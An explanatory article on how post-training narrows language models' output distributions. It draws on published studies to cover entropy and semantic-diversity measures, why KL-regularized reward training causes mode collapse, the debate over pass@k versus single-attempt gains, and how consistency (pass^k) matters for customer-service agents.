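# When Narrowing a Language Model's Output Distribution Helps Users and When It Harms Them

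## What an output distribution is and what it means to narrow it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it. The model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities of all the responses it could produce. A sample is one response drawn at random from that distribution. A chatbot user usually sees only one sample per question.

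Developers build an assistant in two phases. They first train a base model only to predict text, using a very large collection of it. A base model may continue a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through imitation of example responses, learning from preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that pass some check. Post-training usually also puts more of the probability on fewer distinct responses, a change called narrowing. The term is neutral here because narrowing can remove mistakes, good alternatives, or both.

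Which of these it removes depends a lot on the prompt. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) uses "How many divisors does 196 have?" as an example of a problem with a checkable solution (the answer is nine). "Tell me a funny joke" has no such solution and many good responses. Here are ten samples for each prompt from a wide and a narrow model.

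| Prompt | Wide model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| How many divisors does 196 have? | 9, 9, 8, 9, 6, 9, 12, 9, 10, 9 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 9, 9, 9 |
| Tell me a funny joke. | duck in a bar; alligator in a vest; fisherman's tackle box; clothes under trees; chicken at a séance; snowmen and carrots; chicken at a séance (plus two more jokes); firefighters; snowman and snowwoman; atoms | atoms; atoms; chicken at a séance; chicken at a séance; atoms; chicken at a séance; chicken at a séance; bear with no teeth; chicken at a playground; fish hitting a wall |

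The jokes are real output from *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026), which trained two copies of one base model on the same instructions, one with the standard training objective (the narrow column) and one with an objective the paper designed to preserve variety. The divisor answers are only an illustration. Their accuracy roughly matches what *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured on grade-school word problems, where a base model was right in 56% of attempts and a post-trained version of it in 93%.

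The wide model is worse for the divisor question, since nobody wants the answer 12. It is less clear which model is better for jokes. A person who asks once might prefer the narrow model, because some of the wide model's jokes don't work, such as the one where firefighters fight "because they have nine lives". But a person who asks the narrow model ten times gets the séance joke four times.

Temperature, a sampling setting, can also widen or narrow a distribution without any training. The model gives each candidate token a raw score, and the sampling program divides all the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, they have 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the more likely token's probability approaches 1. Temperature only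 rescales the model's existing scores, whereas post-training changes the scores themselves. Karouzos and colleagues cite an earlier finding that temperature cannot recover the variety lost in training.

### Entropy and the effective number of answers

The obvious way to measure variety is to count distinct answers: nine different jokes in the wide column, five in the narrow one. But a count treats a joke that came up once the same as a joke that came up four times. Entropy takes the shares into account. If answer *i* has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

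$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

The surprise of an answer, $-\ln p_i$, is zero when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Entropy is the average surprise of a draw. Few people find units of surprise intuitive, so many researchers instead report $e^H$, the effective number of answers. This is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same entropy.

The narrow model's jokes have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first two contribute 0.367 and 0.361 to the entropy and the other three contribute 0.230 each, for a total of about 1.42. Since $e^{1.42}$ is about 4.1, the narrow model's jokes are about as varied as four equally likely jokes. The same calculation for the wide column, grouping responses by their opening joke, gives 8.7. For the divisor answers, it gives 3.4 for the wide model and 1.4 for the narrow one.

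Computing this sum requires first deciding which responses count as the same answer. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of response variety, uses a common method. It has a language model group the responses to a prompt so that those in each group do the same job for the user, then counts the groups and computes entropy over their shares of the responses.

Distributions with very different shapes can have nearly the same effective number. Three equally likely answers give exactly 3, and one answer with 80% of the probability plus twenty others with 1% each gives almost exactly 3, though users would experience the two very differently. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues therefore interpret the effective number together with the share of the most common answer in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Small samples can also hide variety, because ten draws can contain at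 most ten different answers.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided the sampling problem by asking models for a random integer between 1 and 30, a prompt with few valid answers, and adding up the probability that each model gives to the usual spellings of each integer. A perfectly even distribution would have an effective number of 30. The base version of Google's small open model gemma-3-4b scores 28.5 by Ansari's entropy figures, and the post-trained version scores 1.0, with practically all of its probability on 17. Other models narrowed much less. OLMo-2-7B went from 29.1 to 13.4, and SmolLM2-1.7B only from 28.3 to 24.4. But all 15 pairs of base and post-trained models that gave usable answers narrowed, and sampling settings can't be the explanation because Ansari used temperature 1 with no other adjustment.

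The gemma result is a case of mode collapse, a severe narrowing in which nearly all samples give the same answer although other good responses exist. It also happens with ordinary requests. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that a Qwen3 model asked for a random weekday answers Wednesday about 80% of the time, and that a Gemma-3 model asked for a city names one of the same four about 75% of the time. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that direct requests for a US state kept producing California and Texas. They say this happens partly because the people who rate responses during post-training tend to favor familiar text.

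A model with mode collapse can still have the other answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a set of states with a probability for each, the probabilities came close to how often the states appear in a large body of training text. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes similar findings for numerical distributions, where post-trained models repeat one answer when asked for a draw but describe the distribution correctly when asked for it.

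### Variety of wording and variety of meaning

The four séance jokes in the narrow column differ slightly. One has a question-and-answer format, and another ends with a period where the rest have an exclamation mark. A program that compares strings of characters would count these differences as variety, even though a reader would see the same joke four times. Semantic diversity is the degree to which a set of responses differs in meaning, which is the kind of variety the reader cares about.

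What counts as a difference in meaning also depends on the task. Jain and colleagues define it by whether a user would see two responses as meaningfully different, and their examples show that a small change to a prompt can have a large effect. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" allows no meaningful variety, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" allows about twenty answers. Two solutions to a math problem can differ usefully in method but shouldn't differ in the result.

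Asking people to compare thousands of responses is slow, so most studies use embedding similarity. An embedding model is a separate neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $a$ and $b$:

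$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

For example, the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. To get one figure for a whole set of responses, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt, calculated one minus the cosine for each of the 120 possible pairs, and averaged the results. An average of zero means that all 16 responses have the same meaning.

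They applied this to Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published the checkpoints from each stage of post-training. The average distance between responses across 15 tasks was 0.32 for the base model and 0.12 and 0.11 for two finished assistants. Variety of wording did not fall with it. On prompts for short stories, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for one of the assistants, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its stories were more alike but more varied in wording, so anyone who measured only the wording would have concluded that post-training had increased variety.

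The Vendi score combines embeddings with the effective number. It computes an entropy from the whole table of pairwise similarities and takes the exponential, without first sorting the responses into groups. Sixteen identical responses score 1 and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. The Olmo 3 base model averaged about 3.4 and the finished assistants about 1.8. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) used the same score on reasoning problems and also found the highest values in base models.

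These scores measure meaning only indirectly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two responses to the same prompt typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, so a high score alone is weak evidence that they express the same one.

### Within a model, between models, between people

Everything so far concerns repeated answers from one model. Variety can also decline between models, when systems from different companies give the same answer, and between people, when users' texts, ideas or choices grow more alike. Both kinds of growing similarity are usually called homogenization.

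These losses can occur separately. If ten models each tell only one joke, the effective number within each model is 1. Together they still offer ten jokes if each model's joke is different, but only one if they all tell the séance joke. Ansari's integer results include both cases. When post-trained models were asked for a number from 1 to 10, 7 was the most likely answer in 28 of 33 test conditions. With a range of 1 to 30, individual models were often just as narrow, but their most likely answers differed. Gemma-3-4b settled on 17, and Qwen3-1.7B put 99% of its probability on 15.

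How much work varies from person to person is harder to infer from the models. Users write different prompts, reject suggestions and edit what they keep, all of which could restore some variety. But a million people may consult the same model, and then even a slight bias in its suggestions affects a lot of work.

A user can detect narrowness within one model by asking the same question again, but can't detect the other losses from a single conversation. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) investigates a story that language models keep producing, about an aging lighthouse keeper called Elias. Someone who asks for one story and receives this one has no reason to complain, since it is new to them and may be good. They would notice the problem only if they read what other people received or gave the same request to several companies' models, which few people have a reason to do.

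### The claim for narrow models and the charges against them

The argument for narrowing is that a model that varies less is easier to test, predict and trust. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) bases this argument on the engineering of aircraft and nuclear reactors, where variance is a risk. Flight software has to respond the same way every time, because good average performance is not enough if nobody can predict which run will go badly.

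Consistent faults are easier to find in testing than random ones. If a model mishandles a request at random in 1% of runs, a tester who tries it 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing the fault. If the model mishandles the request every time, the first try exposes the problem, and the developer can fix it or warn users. Rabanser and colleagues therefore prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. They add that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) is harder to audit and budget for if it takes a different route each time, and that users lose trust in a system that approves a request on one run and denies it on the next.

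*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance, the part that changes, and compares failures from variance to industrial accidents. In these terms, narrowing a distribution reduces variance, and the hope is that the remaining bias is at least easy to find. This argument doesn't have to apply to every use of a model. Rabanser and colleagues themselves accept that taking the same route every time may be less desirable in open-ended creative work.

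Critics make three charges against narrowing, one of which is that it removes viewpoints. On questions where reasonable people disagree, a model that always gives the same answer presents one position as the only one, and positions that were already uncommon are the most likely to disappear. Karouzos and colleagues found some of their largest losses of diversity on such questions. In one of the Olmo 3 assistants, semantic diversity fell by 78% on PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and contested topics. They caution that such a score cannot be used to identify which viewpoints disappeared.

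Critics also argue that narrowing hides uncertainty. If a model gives four different dates for the same event, the disagreement is a sign that its answers may be unreliable. Once the distribution has narrowed to a single date, that sign is gone, whether or not the date is right. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that, after post-training, all the sampled answers had the same meaning on 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. That much agreement would be reassuring only if the answers were nearly always correct.

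The remaining objection to narrowing is that if many people take ideas and phrasing from the same few narrow distributions, their own essays, plans and stories may become more alike, even if each person is pleased with the help. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas, and in which writing with a post-trained model made the content of people's texts less diverse.

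## Mathematics and code: how training removes wrong answers and alternative right ones

In mathematics and programming, many problems have more than one correct solution, and training that makes wrong answers rarer can make some of the correct ones rarer too. Narrowing should otherwise be easiest to defend in these fields, because a program can check the answer and users don't want a wrong one.

Karouzos and colleagues measured both effects in Olmo 3. They compared 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts per task. Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and two other sets contain harder algebra and geometry problems from the MATH collection. HumanEval and MBPP ask for short Python functions that must pass a set of tests. IFEval contains instructions with checkable requirements, such as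 a word limit.

### What each stage of training removes

Olmo 3's developers made two assistants. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both went through the same three training stages, but on different data. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
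|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example responses | −62% | −38% |
| Learning from preferences | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% |

In the imitation stage, a model learns to predict example responses token by token, much as the base model did with ordinary text. Think's examples were about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from Think's checkpoint after imitation, rather than from the base model, and then trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider mix of sources, including several GPT models. On the typical task, Instruct regained 40% of the diversity that Think had lost, so its 38% loss is what remained of a larger one.

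Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of teachers. Two related models solve problems in similar ways, and a model trained to match them will be about as uniform as they are. Their comparison can't prove this, because the two sets of examples also differ in other ways, such as the lack of written reasoning in Instruct's examples.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) gives it better support. The paper measures how similar two independent responses to the same prompt are on average, and divides the model's figure by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people. On CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems, four small models started with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64. Imitation training on the human solutions moved all four toward 1, from above or below. The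 paper also proves that the gap between the model's similarity and the human one can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. (KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical.) So imitation pulls a model's variety toward that of its examples and has no built-in tendency to narrow it, but Think's examples probably had little variety.

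Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. It reduced output diversity by 23% in Instruct and only 4% in Think, most likely because Think had already narrowed so much that its better and worse responses were nearly alike.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program checks them, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. The average changes in the table are small, but some individual changes are large. On GSM8K, this stage removed 37% of base-level diversity from Instruct, right after preference training had added 21%.

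The developers also released six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and these kept 93% of its diversity on average. This is only weak evidence that the other two stages cause the loss of diversity, because most of the six models had hardly improved, and a model that has changed little will keep its variety. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. However, one run that trained for longer on code passed HumanEval's tests in 67% of attempts, far more than the base model, and its responses were still as varied overall as the base model's.

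Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were uniform because it reasons before answering. They suppressed the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 75%, but on nearly all tasks the answers became no more varied, so users can't restore the variety by turning the reasoning off.

### Why training on rewards narrows

Suppose each response $y$ has a reward $r(y)$, a number that says how good it is. Training that only maximized the average reward could wander far from normal language, so developers often subtract a penalty for distance from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The quantity to maximize is then

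$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$, and β sets how much it counts. The distribution that maximizes $J$ is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $p^*$ into the first formula, which turns it into $J(p) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is largest when $p$ equals $p^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, in which the reference model is the prior and the reward plays the part of evidence.

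The exponential narrows the distribution. For example, three responses might all be good, but the one most likely under the reference model might also have a slightly higher reward.

| Response | Reference share | Reward | Share at β = 0.05 | Share at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.0 | 88% | 99.3% |
| B | 30% | 0.9 | 7% | 0.4% |
| C | 20% | 0.9 | 5% | 0.3% |

At β = 0.05, the reward difference of 0.1 gives an exponent of 2, which multiplies A's probability relative to B and C by about 7.4. At β = 0.02, the exponent is 5 and the factor is 148. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.6 and then to 1.05, even though B and C are nearly as good as A.

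GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that β is often much smaller than this. At 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better response about 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as an alternative that started out equally likely. On this view, even a model that solved the training problem perfectly would show mode collapse, so collapse isn't a sign that training went wrong. The argument also covers preference training of the kind Olmo 3 went through, which Skobelev and colleagues note has an optimum of the same form.

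*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response that had some probability before training still has some afterwards. The probabilities do stay above zero, but a user who draws even a million samples will almost certainly never see a response with a probability of 10<sup>−43</sup>.

Mathematics and code usually have simpler rewards, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two correct answers then have equal rewards, so the exponentials cancel and the ratio between their probabilities should stay what it was in the reference model. If A and B in the table were correct and C was wrong, A would end with 62.5% and B with 37.5% at any small β. In theory, this kind of training removes errors without changing the relative proportions of correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues stress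 the drawback that a rare correct answer never becomes more likely relative to a common one.

In practice, a model often ends up giving only the common answer. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Over a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up with a single answer, mostly 1, which the base model already favored. The formula predicts that both answers survive, so the collapse must have another cause.

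One cause is that the model trains on its own samples. A correct response that is already common is sampled more often, so it receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). Maximizing average reward doesn't prevent this, because a model that splits its responses between two correct answers scores the same as one that always gives the first. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to this objective and argues that a KL penalty counteracts that pressure without removing it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution exactly. When β is small, training then tends toward the distribution with the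 fewest errors among those the network can represent, however narrow it is.

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, so the formula doesn't describe it. Think regained a little variety at this stage, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the missing penalty helped. A penalty holds a model near its starting point, which protects variety only if the starting point is varied, and Think's wasn't. When training starts from a base model, the penalty can matter much more. In one experiment in *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a base model of 104 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, removing a very small penalty made the entropy collapse, and then the reward crashed.

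### Errors removed and correct answers made alike

A fall in diversity helps users if the lost responses were wrong. To check whether training also removed correct responses, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the average distance in meaning among all 16 responses to a prompt and among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, the distance among all responses fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think. Among correct responses, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. If training had only removed errors, the distance among correct responses would have stayed about the same.

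They report how much of the loss persists among correct responses, which they call genuine narrowing.

| Task | First-attempt accuracy, base model | First-attempt accuracy, Think | Genuine narrowing, share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 45% | 79% | 83% |
| GSM8K and MATH | 21–56% | 51–93% | 57–64% |
| MBPP (code) | 24% | 44% | 38% |
| HumanEval (code) | 2–18% | 88% | under 10% |

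These shares are rough. Dividing one drop by the other for the finished Think model gives about 95% for IFEval, 70% for mathematics and 65% for MBPP. The order is the same, but MBPP is now much closer to mathematics than to HumanEval. The HumanEval figure also depends on few programs, because the base model rarely passed the tests (its pass rate is 2% by one of the paper's counts and 18% by another). The broad result is still believable, because where the base model mostly fails, most of its variety consists of failures, and losing them does no harm.

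In mathematics, the base model had surprisingly little variety to lose. Its correct GSM8K solutions had an effective number of 1.7, and Think's had 1.3. Correct solutions to a word problem all end in the same number, so they differ only in how they explain it. Losing that variety doesn't affect someone who only wants the number, but it may hurt a student who didn't follow the first explanation and asks for another, since the second is likely to resemble the first.

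Correct programs can differ more. Karouzos and colleagues also compared their structure by parsing each program into a tree and measuring how few parts two trees share. The average distance between correct programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think on MBPP, but only from 0.59 to 0.53 on HumanEval. A programmer usually needs one function that works, so this loss of variety is easy to accept too.

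For all of these measurements, the researchers removed Think's written reasoning before comparing responses, so Think may still use different approaches to reach similar final answers. The measurements also cover only one family of small models, and other developers' data could easily give different proportions.

Stories and questions about values have no correct answers, so the same split is impossible there. On prompts for short stories, the effective number fell from 6.9 in the base model, the highest of any task, to 2.6 in both assistants. A language model judge still preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and contested topics, the effective number fell from 4.6 to 1.6, and the judge preferred the assistants' responses in 91% to 94% of comparisons. The models given only reinforcement learning, with no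 reward for story quality, kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but the judge rated their stories no better than the base model's.

The PRISM result is harder to interpret than the stories. Karouzos and colleagues used a second program to estimate whether one text contradicts or implies another, with scores above 1 meaning that contradiction outweighs agreement. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's responses to the same prompt therefore still contradicted each other more than they agreed, even though their embeddings had moved close together. Think may still express several positions, or it may just be inconsistent, and the score can't distinguish the two.

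### When several answers are better than one

Majority voting means drawing several responses and keeping the most frequent answer. It directly tests whether variety is useful, because 16 identical responses contain no more information than one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 responses raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but added only 0.4 points to Think's 93%.

This seemingly large loss from narrowing doesn't hurt users on GSM8K, because a single response from Think is more accurate than a vote over 16 responses from the base model. Both models solved about 95% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so the base model could already find nearly all of the correct answers, but not reliably.

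Voting works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers, and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. A vote over 15 independent responses is right 79% of the time. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, the vote is right only 21% of the time, which is worse than taking a single response. When errors are scattered across many wrong answers, the correct one can win with much less than half of the responses. Arithmetic errors are often scattered, since there are many ways to get a sum wrong.

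On the algebra problems, Karouzos and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 49% both for Think with its reasoning suppressed and for one of the models trained only by reinforcement learning. Voting added 7 points to the first and 15 to the second, whose correct responses were twice as varied. They conclude that variety among correct responses determines how much a model gains from repeated sampling. But a vote counts only the final answers, so varied explanations of the same answer can't affect it. A more likely reason is that models with varied explanations also make more varied mistakes, so a wrong answer is less likely to outvote the correct one.

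Voting lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The base model's accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6%, and Think's from 8.6% to 6.9%, though every model scored so low that the absolute levels are hard to interpret. Karouzos and colleagues explain that when the most common answer is the misconception, concentration on that answer amplifies the error. Either voting or narrowing can cause this concentration, and the vote hurt the wide base model almost as much as the narrow Think. A narrow model has the further disadvantage that its responses no longer differ, so the user gets no warning that the answer may be wrong.

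### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only concentrates it

Voting is useful when nobody can check the answers. When a program can, as with code that has tests, a user can draw many responses and keep any that passes. The relevant measure is then pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. (An agent that has to succeed every time needs pass^k instead.) If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

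$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

Training can help a model solve more problems on the first attempt but fewer over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises this to 90% for the first problem and lowers it to zero for the second. The average success rate for one attempt rises from 10% to 45%. With 64 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99.9% chance of solving each one, while the trained model never solves the second.

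In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which relies on automatic checks. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, code and image-based problems. The trained versions solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In one training run, the success rate of single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

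They concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more dependable without adding new ones. To check whether the base model was only guessing the right number over hundreds of attempts, they read its solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 out of 25. They found the same pattern in code, where guesses rarely pass the tests. They also report that the base model already assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that analysis used only two problems.

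Lower entropy didn't fully explain the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left the first-attempt score about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, can enable a model to solve more problems even as its answers to each one become less varied. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its base model at every $k$. In the Olmo 3 results, Think also learned from DeepSeek-R1 and lost most of its semantic diversity in the process, yet the share of geometry problems it could solve within 16 attempts rose from 50% to 60%.

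In the main reply, Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in pass@256 is a poor test of whether a model has learned anything. Training typically draws 8 responses per problem. If one of the 8 is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)<sup>256</sup>, about one in 700 trillion. Pass@256 is already practically 1, so more training on that problem can't improve it but still concentrates the distribution. Judged by pass@256, most of the updates in an ordinary training run are wasted or harmful. The claim that pass@256 can't improve is slightly too strong, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% can also produce one lucky success in 8, and its pass@256 is only 92%.

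Their experiments support the argument. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the first-attempt score on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer in 8 responses, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

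So the two groups disagree less about the measurements than about how to interpret them. Both find that ordinary training reduces the total number of problems a model can solve with many attempts. Chen and colleagues show that the model learns to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve others, which rules out the strongest version of Yue and colleagues' claim, that nothing new is ever learned. The weaker version, that ordinary training produces no net gain, still holds because the losses were larger.

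Later work hasn't settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the first group's view, finding that training improved results by changing the final output distribution and did not reshape the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Ring-Zero* reports results more favorable to reinforcement learning, from much larger models. A trillion-parameter base model reached 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, a difficult high-school competition, after a first stage of reinforcement learning with no human-written solutions to imitate. The 104-billion-parameter version reached 65.3%. The larger model's score rose to 92.5% after the developers retrained its base model on filtered solutions from the first stage and ran reinforcement learning again. However, these are all single-attempt scores, which would rise whether training added ability or only concentrated it. Yue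 and colleagues' models had at most 32 billion parameters, so their result may not carry over to the largest systems.

The dispute matters mainly to people who can check many attempts automatically. For someone who asks a mathematics question once, the trained model is better in every one of these studies. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the harm in problems that the base model solves only occasionally. If the base model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, a programmer who runs 200 attempts against a set of tests will solve it 98% of the time. If training removes that rare solution, the programmer won't find it by running more attempts.

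## Agents that repeat the same task: consistency, retries and systematic failure

A programmer with a set of tests loses little when an attempt fails, but when a company lets an agent decide refund requests, the first decision goes straight to the customer. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five runs and denies it on the other two, given the same order and policy each time. If two passengers in the same circumstances get different decisions, the airline's reputation suffers and it may face a lawsuit. Passengers who notice will also keep asking until the agent agrees.

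Variation is even harder to accept when nobody can undo the action. An agent that tidies a shared drive correctly for 99 nights and deletes a folder on the hundredth has done damage that a later run can't repair. A clinic needs the agent that answers its messages to give patients with the same symptoms the same advice about coming in, whatever day they write. The case for narrowing is strongest in jobs like these, because a second, different answer has no value.

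### Success on every attempt

The usual measure of this kind of dependability is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all $k$ attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it along with a benchmark that simulates customer service. The agent gets a shop's or an airline's database, tools for changing it and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, for example one who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed. After the conversation, which can vary between attempts, a program compares the database with the only final state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow.

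If the agent succeeds on task $t$ with probability $p_t$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k} .$$

Nobody knows $p_t$ exactly, so Yao and colleagues run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and calculate the fraction of possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With 6 successes in 8 runs, the estimated chance that two attempts both succeed is 15/28, or 54%. Squaring the observed success rate of 6/8 would give 56%, but that method slightly overestimates the chance on average.

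GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding eight times in a row, was only about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so its success rate must have been high on some tasks and very low on others.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while model B always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two. An ordinary benchmark, which runs each task once, would give them the same score.

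| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Success on all five attempts (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 99.97% | 80% |

Model A's figures are $0.8^5$ and $1-0.2^5$. If a checker can recognize a correct result, A can try again after a failure and needs an average of 1.25 attempts per task. The checker doesn't help B, which wastes five attempts on each task it can't do.

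With two attempts and a fixed average success rate, any rise in pass^2 lowers pass@2 by the same amount. Since $p^2 + 1-(1-p)^2 = 2p$ for every task, the two measures always add up to twice the average success rate. A scores 64% and 96%, B scores 80% on both, and each pair adds up to 160%. With more attempts the sums no longer match, but concentrating the same number of failures in fewer tasks still raises pass^k and lowers pass@k.

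Narrowing tends to produce models like B. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on eight tasks and 40% of the time on two, which again averages 80%. Its pass^5 is 47% and its pass@5 is 98%. If it is narrowed until it always gives its most common answer to each task, it will always succeed on the eight tasks, and it will always fail on the other two if most of its failures there take the same form. It has then become model B, and its random failures have become systematic.

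Narrowing model A in the same way would eliminate its errors, because its most common answer is correct on every task. Like majority voting, narrowing removes the occasional errors on tasks a model usually gets right, but also the occasional successes on tasks where it usually makes the same mistake.

Whether B is then good enough depends on whether the developer can find and avoid its failures. Testing each task once reveals both tasks that B fails. If these are, say, refunds on group bookings and on tickets bought with gift cards, the company can send those requests to its staff and let the agent handle the rest without errors. Sending certain types of request to staff doesn't help in the same way with model A, because it fails one time in five on every task.

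But there may be no way to recognize the failing requests in advance. B then fails the same customers every time, even if they ask again. Rabanser and colleagues recount how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling, which the airline's policy ruled out. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. A chatbot that gave this answer every time would have exposed the airline to the same liability with every passenger who asked, but the airline could also have found the mistake from the first complaint.

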